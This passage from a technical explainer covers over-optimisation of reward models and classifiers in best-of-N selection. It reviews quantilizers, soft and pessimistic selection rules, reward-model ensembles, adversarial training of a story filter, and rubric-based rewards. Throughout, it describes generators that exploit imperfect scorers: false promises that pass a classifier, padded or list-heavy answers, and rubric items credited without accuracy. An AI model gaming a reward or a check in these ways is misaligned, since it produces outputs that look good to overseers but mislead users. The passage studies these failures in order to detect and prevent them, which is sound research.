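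The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer has little advantage over its generator, because it is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful. The example supports this in one sense, since keeping the top 31% makes good drafts and false promises each 3.2 times as common. The shop still benefits, because good drafts were already common and false promises were rare. The post also considers the rule inefficient for what it achieves. Keeping the top fraction q requires an average of 1/q drafts per survivor, which is about three at 31% but 100 at 1%.

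MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A pipeline has a similar problem when it trains on the outputs that pass its filter, because the 1/q limit compounds with each round.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee in terms of quality. Carey splits true quality into the score and a remainder that the score omits. If the remainder is never positive and averages −k over unfiltered outputs, the average quality of the survivors is at least their average score minus k/q, where q is the fraction kept. But if the score can underrate some outputs without limit, a quantilizer no longer gives the best guarantee. If it can also overrate outputs without limit, only unfiltered output has any guarantee.

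Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games with misleading scores. The quantilizers learned to imitate the top-scoring share of human demonstrations. In all three, they got a better true result than a program trained to maximise the score. Imitating the top 1% was substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations in one task, where the score rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitating all the demonstrations. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. It had 380 demonstrations, so the strictest filter left about four to learn from.

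### A cap on N

The most familiar remedy is to keep best-of-N but draw fewer drafts. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) observed a decline beyond N = 32 with a reward model trained on limited data. They also cite an experiment by Dubois and colleagues (2023) in which quality fell beyond N = 16 when a quarter of the reward model's training labels were wrong. Capping N at these values would have prevented both declines. A cap saves computing power, but it gives up the benefit of a wider search on messages where good drafts are rare.

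Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* Let ε² be the average squared difference between score and true quality over the generator's ordinary drafts. Best-of-N makes no draft more than N times as likely as it was under the generator, so the winner's average squared error is at most N·ε² and its average error is at most √N·ε. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound on average error is 0.2 at N = 4 and 0.5 at N = 25. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss grows at about this rate in some cases.

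A small N limits the error, but it may leave the batch without a good draft. Because N is the only setting, even the best cap on it can leave best-of-N well short of what another rule would achieve with the same scores. Huang and colleagues show that, in the general case, best-of-N's guaranteed loss shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the classifier's error, while the best achievable loss shrinks in proportion to ε. Cutting the classifier's error to 1/100 would therefore cut the best rule's loss to 1/100, but best-of-N's guaranteed loss only to about 1/22.

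One important exception is that best-of-N with a well-chosen cap is nearly optimal when an ideal selector would not need to make any single draft much more likely. This is usually true when answers are simply right or wrong, because the ideal selector picks evenly among the right ones.

### Soft Best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson

Soft Best-of-N draws N drafts and chooses among them at random, with better odds for higher scores. If draft i has score rᵢ, its chance of selection is

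exp(λ·rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ·rⱼ).

At λ = 0 every draft has the same chance of being selected, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-N. With λ = 10, three drafts that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have chances of 72%, 27% and 1%. An overrated draft is therefore not always selected when another draft scores only slightly lower.

If λ stays fixed, adding drafts strengthens the selection only up to a limit. In the 30/69/1 example, if each draft's score is its position in the ranking, the chance of selecting a good reply from a very large batch settles at 86% with λ = 11.5 and 37% with λ = 100. A large λ therefore over-optimises just as a large N does.

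Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson as an alternative with one setting instead of two. For each message, the pipeline draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with the result. If positions again serve as scores, a draft at position u becomes

(μu + 1)·e^(μ(u−1))

times as likely as before.

This factor closely resembles the exponential weighting that gives the highest average score for a given KL divergence. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that Best-of-Poisson's divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum for the same average score. This efficiency does not protect against a faulty score. In the 30/69/1 example, the chance of a good reply peaks at 86% with μ = 10 and falls to 37% with μ = 99, much like best-of-N with the same average number of drafts.

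Both rules need a sensible setting. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' three-step method for choosing one, uses a set of drafts with both proxy scores and true-quality labels.

1. Replace each proxy score with its position in the ranking, from 0 to 1.
2. For a given setting, use the labels to estimate how fast true quality would change if selection became slightly stronger.
3. Search for the setting at which this rate of change is zero.

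When Soft Best-of-N uses each draft's position in the ranking as its score, the rate at which average true quality changes with λ equals the covariance between true quality and position among the selected drafts. While this covariance is positive, higher-ranked drafts are still better on average, so a larger λ improves quality. The search for λ ends when position no longer predicts quality among the selected drafts.

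The method doesn't need the generator's probabilities or any training, and the labelling happens only once. But a zero rate of change can mark a low point as well as a peak. HedgeTune relies on a theorem that quality has at most one turning point, and that theorem does not hold in general. In the earlier counterexample, where one draft in 10,000 was excellent, a search between N = 100 and N = 10,000 would settle near N = 460, where quality is lowest. Plotting estimated quality for every setting uses the same labels and avoids this mistake.

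Khalaf and colleagues tested the rules with small proxy reward models trained on a gold model's choices. For some of the proxies, a quarter of the training labels were wrong. They used 800 prompts with 12,600 replies each. Where over-optimisation occurred, a well-chosen setting avoided it. When a proxy was misleading at every strength, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the score. The experiment shows that good settings exist, but because so many gold scores were available, it does not show how reliably one could find them with a few hundred human labels.

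### A penalty for unusual drafts

Soft Best-of-N still looks only at the score. Jinnai and colleagues add a second consideration, how much a draft resembles the others in its batch. Their rule picks the draft with the highest value of

score + β × average similarity to the batch.

The similarity part is calculated as in minimum Bayes risk decoding, which translation systems use. At β = 0 the rule is best-of-N. With a very large β, it picks the most typical draft, and the reward model's score has almost no effect.

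Suppose the nine-paragraph reply scores 0.95 with an average similarity of 0.55, and an ordinary draft scores 0.90 with an average similarity of 0.80. With β = 0.5, the totals are 1.23 and 1.30, so the rule selects the ordinary draft. The reasoning is that the classifier is more likely to be wrong about a draft unlike those the generator usually writes.

A more obvious penalty would use the generator's own probabilities, as a KL penalty does in training. Jinnai and colleagues found that this mostly failed to improve on best-of-N. Probability is a poor measure of how typical a reply's meaning is, since replacing "I will" with "I'll" changes the probability without changing the meaning. They instead measured similarity by converting each reply into a list of numbers with a sentence-embedding model and comparing the lists.

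They tested the rule on general instructions and on requests about helpfulness and harmlessness, with batches of up to 128 replies. The three proxies correlated only weakly with the gold model, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.40. The penalty beat both best-of-N and selection by similarity alone in most settings. It lowered the proxy score and raised the gold score. A model trained on preference data selected by the rule also got higher gold scores than one trained on data from best-of-N.

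These gains depend on β, which Jinnai and colleagues chose using gold scores on 1,000 separate prompts. The best values ranged from 0.05 to 20, partly because the reward models use different scales. For the OpenAssistant reward model, the best value on all three sets of prompts was 20, the largest they tried, so an even stronger penalty might have worked better. Tuning seems to need little data, since in a later check as few as ten prompts gave a β close to the best one.

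The number of comparisons needed to compare every pair of drafts grows with N², and Jinnai and colleagues list speed as a limitation. With their similarity measure, however, comparing each draft with the average of the batch gives the same ranking with fewer comparisons.

The more serious weakness is that a draft may be unusual because it is better. If 95 drafts misunderstand a customer's question and five understand it, the penalty falls more heavily on the five. The penalty may also miss false promises, because a reply that falsely offers a refund in one sentence and is otherwise ordinary may be very similar to the rest of the batch.

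### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues designed a rule that separates the two jobs of N. One setting, β, controls how strongly the rule selects, and N only has to be large enough to carry out that selection accurately. The rule gives a draft with score r the weight

w = max(0, (r − c)/β),

where c is a cutoff that makes the weights average 1 over the batch. Drafts below the cutoff have no chance of selection, and above it the chance rises in a straight line with the score. Lowering β raises the cutoff and strengthens selection.

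The pipeline goes through the batch in order and accepts each draft with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any score could have. It sends the first draft it accepts. If it accepts none, it sends one more draft regardless of its score.

The straight line comes from penalising chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. Chi-squared divergence depends on the square of the change in each output's likelihood, so it penalises large increases much more heavily. Like a quantilizer, the rule sets a firm limit on how much more likely any draft can become, but the likelihood rises gradually with the score instead of jumping at a cutoff. Huang and colleagues call the rule pessimistic because it treats the score as least reliable where selection must make a rare draft much more common.

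In the 30/69/1 example, with positions as scores and β = 0.05, the cutoff is at position 0.68 and 94% of selected drafts are good. Drawing more drafts does not change either figure. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β and a large enough N, the loss from classifier error stays below a fixed bound. Quality can still fall as N grows if a smaller batch did better than the bound guarantees. With the best β, the guarantee is within a constant factor of the best any rule can achieve.

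They compared the rule with best-of-N at N = 8,192, with Phi-3-Mini as the generator. The table shows the percentage improvement in GSM8K accuracy over an unfiltered answer.

| Reward model | Pessimistic rule | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.9 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma-RM | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 4.1 ± 1.1 |
| Llama-RM | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.1 ± 1.0 |
| ArmoRM | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |

The pessimistic rule prevented the damage from the OpenAssistant model, but the remaining improvement was close to zero. With the two best reward models, best-of-N did as well as the pessimistic rule. Results were similar on MATH and on maths and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Across the three benchmarks and four reward models, the pessimistic rule had the higher average in eight of twelve comparisons, but the ranges do not overlap only for the OpenAssistant result in the table.

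The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, since Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but fixed N in advance for best-of-N. A well-chosen N might have removed much of the difference. They suspect that the gains are small because the answers are either right or wrong, the case in which, under their theory, a tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal. The rule may be more useful for tasks where answers can be partly right, such as written proofs, but they leave that to future work.

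### Adapting to each batch of scores

A single setting may be too cautious for some messages and too bold for others. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, then adjusts the rule for each message according to how the scores are spread near the top.

1. Take roughly the √N highest scores in the batch and measure how far each falls short of 1.
2. Divide the shortfall of the next-best draft by each of these shortfalls, and average the logarithms of the results. Call the average κ.
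3. Calculate α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a fixed setting.
4. Choose a draft at random, with probability proportional to [1 + (α − 1)·r/τ]^(1/(α−1)), where a smaller τ means stronger selection.

When α is close to 1, this is Soft Best-of-N. When α is 2, the weight rises in a straight line with the score.

Hsu and colleagues call scores with a large κ heavy-tailed, meaning that many drafts score close to the maximum. This differs from heavy-tailed error, where a few scores are enormously wrong. They argue for bold selection when high scores are rare and cautious selection when they are common. Their argument relies on upper limits on the loss from each rule, which suggest which rule is safer but don't prove which one gives better replies.

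Suppose the three highest scores are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96, and the next is 0.92. Then κ is 1.39, and with κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.93, close to the most cautious setting. If the top scores are instead 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, followed by 0.77, κ is 0.09 and α is 1.48. But κ is also high, at 1.95, for a batch that scores 0.999, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a high κ doesn't show whether one draft or several scored near the maximum.

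Hsu and colleagues used three generators and four reward models, and sampled up to 1,024 answers to each question from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. They report that best-of-N and Soft Best-of-N eventually lost accuracy as N grew, while the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic rule and avoided the later decline. They saw the same pattern on open-ended instructions, where they used a reward model's scores as the measure of true quality.

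The comparison may be unfair to the pessimistic rule. Hsu and colleagues' formula for it has no adjustable cutoff, so every draft with a score above zero keeps some chance of selection. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this version can never select more strongly than best-of-2. In the 30/69/1 example, best-of-2 gives a good reply only half the time, while Huang and colleagues' own version of the rule does so 94% of the time. If the experiments used the version without a cutoff, that could explain why the rule stopped improving early.

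Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of κ is noisy for batches of fewer than 50 drafts and can be wrong when the scores form several clusters. The method also has more settings to validate than the other rules.

### How the rules compare

The next table gives each rule's best result in the 30/69/1 example, using positions as scores. All rules except best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson use a very large batch. The table omits the similarity penalty, which depends on the text of the drafts, and Best-of-Tails, which varies with the batch.

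| Rule | Setting | Largest increase in any draft's likelihood | Good replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold filter with random choice | q = 0.31 | 3.2 times | 97% |
| Pessimistic rule | β = 0.05 | 6.3 times | 94% |
| Best-of-N | N = 10 | 10 times | 88% |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 10 | 11 times | 86% |
| Soft Best-of-N | λ = 11.5 | 11.5 times | 86% |

The order depends on how much each rule favours the very top of the ranking, where the false promises are. Another classifier would give a different order. In the winner's-curse example, where higher-ranked drafts are always better on average, the strongest selection would give the best replies.

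The rules also differ in what they need. The table below includes the probability-based KL penalty that Jinnai and colleagues tried.

| Rule | Needs true-quality labels | Needs generator probabilities | Does it keep improving with N? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold filter with random choice | To choose q well | No | Levels off | Can multiply the generator's faults by 1/q |
| Cap on N | To choose the cap | No | Stops at the cap | One setting controls both search and caution |
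| Soft Best-of-N | To choose λ, as in HedgeTune | No | Levels off, perhaps after a fall | Still favours the very top |
| Best-of-Poisson | To choose μ, as in HedgeTune | No | Not if μ is too large | Little safer than best-of-N |
| Best-of-N with KL penalty | To choose its strength | Yes | No evidence that it does | Rarely beats best-of-N |
| Best-of-N with similarity penalty | To choose β | No | No guarantee | Rejects good but unusual drafts |
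| Pessimistic rule | To choose β | No | Levels off above a guaranteed minimum | Little measured gain with good reward models |
| Best-of-Tails | To validate its settings | No | No decline reported up to 1,024 | Judges reliability from the scores alone |

If a rule uses only scores, the expected quality of the drafts it selects is a weighted average of Q(u), so it can't exceed the highest value of Q. In the earlier example with Laplace errors, a draft had at most a 54% chance of being good, however high its score, so no choice of threshold, λ or β could raise the expected share of good replies above 54%. The similarity penalty could in principle do better, but only because it also uses the text of the drafts.

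Even reaching the highest value of Q requires knowing where it is. A second shop could have drafts with exactly the same scores, but with excellent replies in the top 1% instead of false promises. The first shop should choose at random from the top 31%, while the second should draw as many drafts as it can and send the highest scorer. Nobody could tell from the scores alone which shop is which, so nearly every rule needs some labels to set its strength.

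Huang and colleagues put a number on this limit. Suppose one draft in 25 is good, so that an ideal selector makes each good draft 25 times as likely, and the classifier's error ε is 0.1. For any selection rule, however many drafts it draws, there is then a case in which its average quality falls at least

¼ × √(25 × 0.1²) = 0.125

short of the ideal selector's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving the classifier's error would halve this minimum loss.

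## Making the classifier harder to exploit

The shop can also improve the classifier. The gold-model experiments showed that a larger model and more labels both help, but the shop would still be relying on a single classifier, and a wide enough search may find drafts that it scores too highly.

### Combining several classifiers

An ensemble is a group of scorers trained for the same job. Suppose the shop trains five classifiers on the same labelled replies, each from a different random seed. All five score an honest draft at 0.80. Four score a false promise at 0.98, but the fifth scores it at 0.20. The table shows three ways to combine the scores.

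| Combined score | Honest draft | False promise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Lowest score (worst case) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The mean only dilutes a large error, so the draft with the false promise still ranks first here. Worst-case scoring removes the error as long as one member scores the draft correctly, but it also penalises any good draft that one member underrates. The last method subtracts λ times the variance of the five scores, with λ = 0.5 here, to penalise drafts on which the members disagree.

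Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Their main ensemble had five reward models of 44 million parameters each, trained on the same data from different seeds. They ran best-of-N up to N = 12,500 (8.4 nats), once with clean training labels and once with a quarter of the labels wrong, roughly how often human labellers disagree.

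Worst-case and variance-penalised scoring showed no over-optimisation with clean or noisy labels, but averaging the ensemble members' scores led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. At the largest N, ensembles improved on the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Four or five members gave most of the gain.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The two cautious methods reduced it but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

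The winner's-curse example suggests why a few classifiers are enough. In it, the draft that one classifier picked from 100 was 1.77 units better than the average draft, and a perfect judge's pick was 2.51 units better. Averaging the scores of five classifiers with independent errors would raise the gain from 1.77 to 2.29 units. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, five classifiers would give a gain of 1.98 units, and adding more could not raise it above 2.05.

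### When all the classifiers make the same mistake

Classifiers that share training data and an underlying model probably share many errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the underlying model matters. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, and trained five reward models from each. They repeated this at three model sizes and on three tasks, two of which used human comparisons.

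On ordinary validation data, all 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate. But under best-of-16, two reward models with different pretraining chose different winners more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining also rated each other's winners too highly.

An ensemble works better if its members have different pretraining. When the largest reward models selected summaries of Reddit posts, the selected summaries beat an unselected one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members did not. All three figures may be too high, because the judge was an even larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. A separate language model also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single reward models.

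Even the more varied ensembles failed when Eisenstein and colleagues used them for reinforcement learning. On the assistant task, about half of the trained model's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the training data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. An ensemble can't correct such errors if all its members make them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models give usefully different scores to borderline cases but err in the same direction on outputs far from their training data.

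This only partly contradicts Coste and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues found these failures in reinforcement learning, and their best-of-N tests stopped at N = 64, or 3.2 nats. Coste and colleagues' gold model may also have shared some of the ensemble's errors, which would have hidden those errors.

Adding a second classifier helps little if it shares most of the first one's errors. In the 30/69/1 example, 1% of drafts are false promises that the classifier accepts. Suppose the shop adds a second classifier and requires both to accept a draft. If the second accepts 90% of the false promises that get past the first, the share of falsely accepted drafts drops only from 1% to 0.9%, and the chance that best-of-100 sends a good reply rises only from 37% to 40%. If the second accepted only 1% of those false promises, the chance would be 99%. Requiring both also rejects more good drafts. If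 each classifier wrongly rejects a different 5% of them, the shop loses 10%.

Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so developers have looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward-model design, describes several. One uses a single large network with several small scoring layers on top. Another trains a small add-on for each member, which earlier work found more effective against reward hacking than separate scoring layers. A third averages the parameters of several reward models into one. In all three, the members can share the same pretraining, so these methods probably lose some of the variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

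A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one member of the ensemble might add 5 points to every draft for a particular message without changing its own ranking. That member would then hardly ever supply the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty during training that keeps each pair's scores centred near zero.

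### Labelling the survivors

The shop can also look for its classifier's mistakes directly and train on them:

1. Run the pipeline at the planned strength and have staff label a sample of the survivors.
2. Add these drafts to the training set, including the ones that the classifier overrated.
3. Retrain the classifier, run the pipeline again and label the new survivors.

Labels on survivors are much more informative than labels on random drafts. In the 30/69/1 example, 500 random drafts contain about five false promises, while 500 best-of-100 winners contain about 317. The shop has to generate 50,000 drafts to get those winners, but generating a draft usually costs far less than having someone read it.

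One round of labelling and retraining is rarely enough. Once the classifier rejects false promises, the filter favours whatever the classifier now overrates most, which may be a fault too rare to have shown up before. Some of the labels should also go to rejected drafts, because the surviving drafts include none of the good ones that the classifier wrongly rejected. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes regular rounds of fresh human feedback as costly and slow. Such rounds also work only for faults that the labellers notice.

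### Adversarial training of a story filter

A team can pay people to look for the classifier's mistakes instead of waiting for them to appear among the outputs that pass the filter. This is adversarial training, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried it on a filter in 2022 (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured.

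The first classifier learned from about 166,000 labelled examples. Ziegler and colleagues then added the results of three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Examples added to training |
|---|---|
| Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe | 1,492 |
| GPT-3 paraphrased those passages | 12,514 |
| Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that showed which words affected the score and suggested replacements | 4,904 |

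Each time, they removed the same number of ordinary examples, so any improvement came from the kind of data and not the amount.

Contractors took about twice as long to find a mistake in the final classifier as in the original. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining mistakes also seemed milder. One of the worst for the original classifier was a passage revealing that a character had lost a hand, while the worst in a small sample for the final one only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, they could still find passages with direct injuries.

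Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. Among about 100,000 new examples, 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier missed two of these, and the later versions missed two or three. With so few misses, the test could not show whether the final classifier was safer in normal use.

Much of the filter's reliability came from its strict threshold. It rejected any continuation with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. Human raters still thought the accepted text was about as good as unfiltered text, presumably because most stories can continue in many harmless ways. Quality might suffer more in tasks with fewer acceptable outputs, such as answering a customer's question about a refund.

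The filter also selected only weakly. It accepted 40% to 50% of the generator's continuations, which is less than one nat of selection. The contractors searched much harder for errors than the pipeline did, so the time they needed to find them probably predicts the classifier's performance under strong selection better than the miss rate does.

### Reweighting old labels

Designers of proteins and materials often can't afford new labels. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, retrain the predictor on the old measurements with new weights as the search proceeds. They call the predictor an oracle. Measured design x gets the weight

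w(x) = p_search(x) / p_train(x),

where p_search is its probability under the current search and p_train its probability under the original data. If the search is now ten times as likely to propose a certain kind of material as the original data were to contain it, measurements of that kind count ten times as much.

This makes the predictor concentrate on the designs that the search is now considering, but it leaves less data to learn from. Fannjiang and Listgarten measure the loss with the effective sample size,

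n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

Suppose 990 of 1,000 measurements have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten have a weight of 50. The effective sample size is 14. Raising each weight to the power 0.2 increases it to about 946, but the predictor then concentrates much less on the new region. Fannjiang and Listgarten used this power in their main experiment.

One experiment tested reweighting on the design of high-temperature superconductors. It trained the predictor on simulated data that resembled the lower 80% of about 21,000 known materials, then ran six search algorithms with and without reweighting. Estimates from a second model, trained on all the known materials, were treated as the true temperatures. For every algorithm, reweighting raised the median true temperature of the predictor's top-ranked designs, by between 8 and 33 degrees. The share of top designs that beat the best material in the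 training data was at most 0.14% without reweighting and reached 4.4% for one algorithm with it.

However, among that algorithm's top designs, the predictor's scores had a correlation of only 0.01 with true quality, with or without reweighting. The search had moved to a better region, but within that region the scores were almost useless for choosing which materials to make.

Reweighting also adds no information about designs unlike any in the data. The shop could give more weight to past replies that resemble its generator's current drafts, but if staff never marked a reply that contained a false promise, no choice of weights would teach the classifier to recognise such replies.

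### Several narrow checks

A classifier that estimates overall helpfulness can go wrong in many ways, and its score doesn't show why a draft passed. A rubric instead lists specific criteria with weights, such as "gives the delivery date" or "promises nothing outside the refund policy". A verifier, usually another language model, answers yes or no to each criterion, and the score is the share of the total weight that the draft earns.

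A program can check some criteria exactly, for example by comparing a refund with the amount in the order database. A wrong amount fails this check even if it looks plausible, but the check covers only what someone thought to test. Incomplete tests caused the false positives in the programming experiments.

Grounding checks compare each claim in a draft with a source. The factual summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment show the weakness of these checks, since a less informative summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. A reply that only thanks the customer for writing would pass, so the check also needs to require an answer to the customer's question.

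Averaging a pipeline's checks can also make it easier to exploit, because a draft can make up for a serious failure by passing other checks. Suppose nine criteria reward useful details, a tenth forbids promises outside the refund policy, and all ten have equal weight. A draft that makes a forbidden promise but includes all nine details scores 0.9, while one that makes no such promise but lacks two details scores 0.8. If the shop instead sends only replies that pass the tenth criterion, useful details can't make up for a forbidden promise.

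*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies a related problem in medical rubrics. If a reminder to drink water scores as much as a correct decision about how urgent a case is, a model in training will learn the reminder first because it is much easier. The paper tests this incentive by altering answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the score considerably, and recommending an unjustified high-risk test did not lower the score because no criterion prohibited it. Best-of-N has a similar bias towards easy criteria, since more drafts meet them than meet hard ones.

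#### Rubrics among the best answers

Rubrics are least reliable for comparing strong answers, which is where strong selection most depends on them. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt and a smaller model apply it. The resulting rankings matched GPT-4.1's own preferences on 66.2% of answer pairs from a weak model, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. They counted ties as errors, so 40.3% does not mean that the rubric was worse than guessing. Many good answers probably met the same criteria, so the rubric could not separate them.

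One remedy is to take the two highest-scoring answers in a pool, ask a language model how they differ, and add the difference to the rubric. In one example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the rubric required a mention of urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After several rounds, agreement on the stronger answers rose to between 48% and 49%.

The better rubrics also delayed over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, although quality still declined with long enough training. In the health experiment, the model trained with them beat a stronger reference model on 34.4% of prompts, compared with 21.7% for the model trained with the original rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, but scores on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

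#### Errors in applying a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate mistakes in applying a rubric from mistakes in the rubric itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three newer models from different companies checked the verifiers' decisions. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria the verifier had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three checkers rejected.

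| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, the weak verifier wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria, so it looked much better in an ordinary test than it proved to be. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger verifier was still improving when training ended.

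The stronger verifier made about a seventh as many of these errors, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The most common error, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. A rubric writer can prevent some of these errors by splitting a criterion such as "gives the delivery date and the tracking number" in two. In other cases, the verifiers treated an implied statement as if the answer had made it, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one.

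A better verifier did not solve the second problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger verifier to those of the original model, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content, so longer answers with more claims could score well even if some claims were wrong.

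Two other papers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so the model never trains twice on exactly the same rubric. The paper also reports that on tasks unlike the training data, rubric rewards led to the same rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Leaving out criteria at random can't help with a fault that no criterion covers, so the two methods may work best together.

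### Why the most accurate classifier may not be the best teacher

If a classifier ranks every pair of drafts correctly, best-of-N always sends the best draft in the batch, so no other classifier could do better. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that another classifier can do better in reinforcement learning, which depends on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order.

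Suppose the shop's generator often writes three kinds of draft: bad, good and excellent. One classifier scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0.10, 0.90 and 0.80. The first ranks all three correctly, so it is the better choice for best-of-N. But in reinforcement learning it provides only a weak training signal, because a bad draft gets almost the same reward as an excellent one. The second wrongly ranks good drafts above excellent ones, but it quickly trains the generator to avoid bad drafts.

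Razin and colleagues call the spread of scores over the generator's own outputs the reward variance. They prove that the time training needs to raise average quality by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance of the scores to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long. Multiplying every score by a constant also changes the variance, so all the reward models were put on the same scale before they were compared.

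The main experiment used an existing reward model as the gold model and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter generator for six passes through the prompts. One proxy kept the gold model's exact ranking but put the scores closer together.

| Reward model | Pairs of the generator's outputs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the generator's outputs | 66% | 0.630 |
| Trained only on other models' outputs | 59% | 0.314 |
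| Gold model | 100% | 0.256 |
| Gold ranking with squeezed scores | 100% | 0.111 |

The squeezed version raised the gold score more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes, training on one proxy worked better than training on the gold model's own scores. After one pass, the increase in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's outputs. The average of variance and a broader measure of accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

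The advantage of an inaccurate reward model is temporary. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell, as in other cases of over-optimisation. Razin and colleagues therefore recommend checking the variance of a reward model's scores as well as its accuracy, but don't recommend choosing an inaccurate model.

The right classifier for the shop depends on how it uses the scores. For best-of-N, only the order of the scores matters, especially near the top. The same is true if the shop fine-tunes its generator on the winners, because the size of a winner's score doesn't affect the training. If the shop uses the scores directly in reinforcement learning, it also needs a classifier that gives clearly different scores to the drafts its generator usually writes.

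How much a classifier can improve a generator depends on the generator as well as the classifier. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model was not the same for every generator. One of the four had the highest score variance for every generator, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest improvement in quality. A public ranking of reward models by accuracy is therefore not enough to identify which one will improve a particular generator most.

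## How to detect over-optimisation and decide when to stop

Because the results of selection depend on the generator, a team has to measure them on its own candidates. Before settling on an N for best-of-N, the shop could run this audit:

1. Take a representative set of past messages, draw the same number of drafts for each, and rank each message's drafts by score. There should be several times as many drafts per message as the largest N under consideration.
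2. Have careful staff judge the true quality of a sample of drafts without seeing the scores. Sample the top of the ranking much more heavily than the rest.
3. Plot average quality against position in the ranking. This is an estimate of Q, the curve that determines quality at every N.
4. Compute the best-of-N curve from the same labels.
5. Choose N on half of the messages and test it on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

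The fourth step needs no new drafts. If a message has K drafts, and the one ranked j-th from the bottom has quality qⱼ, then the average quality of the best of N drafts from that pool is

V(N) = Σⱼ qⱼ · C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N),

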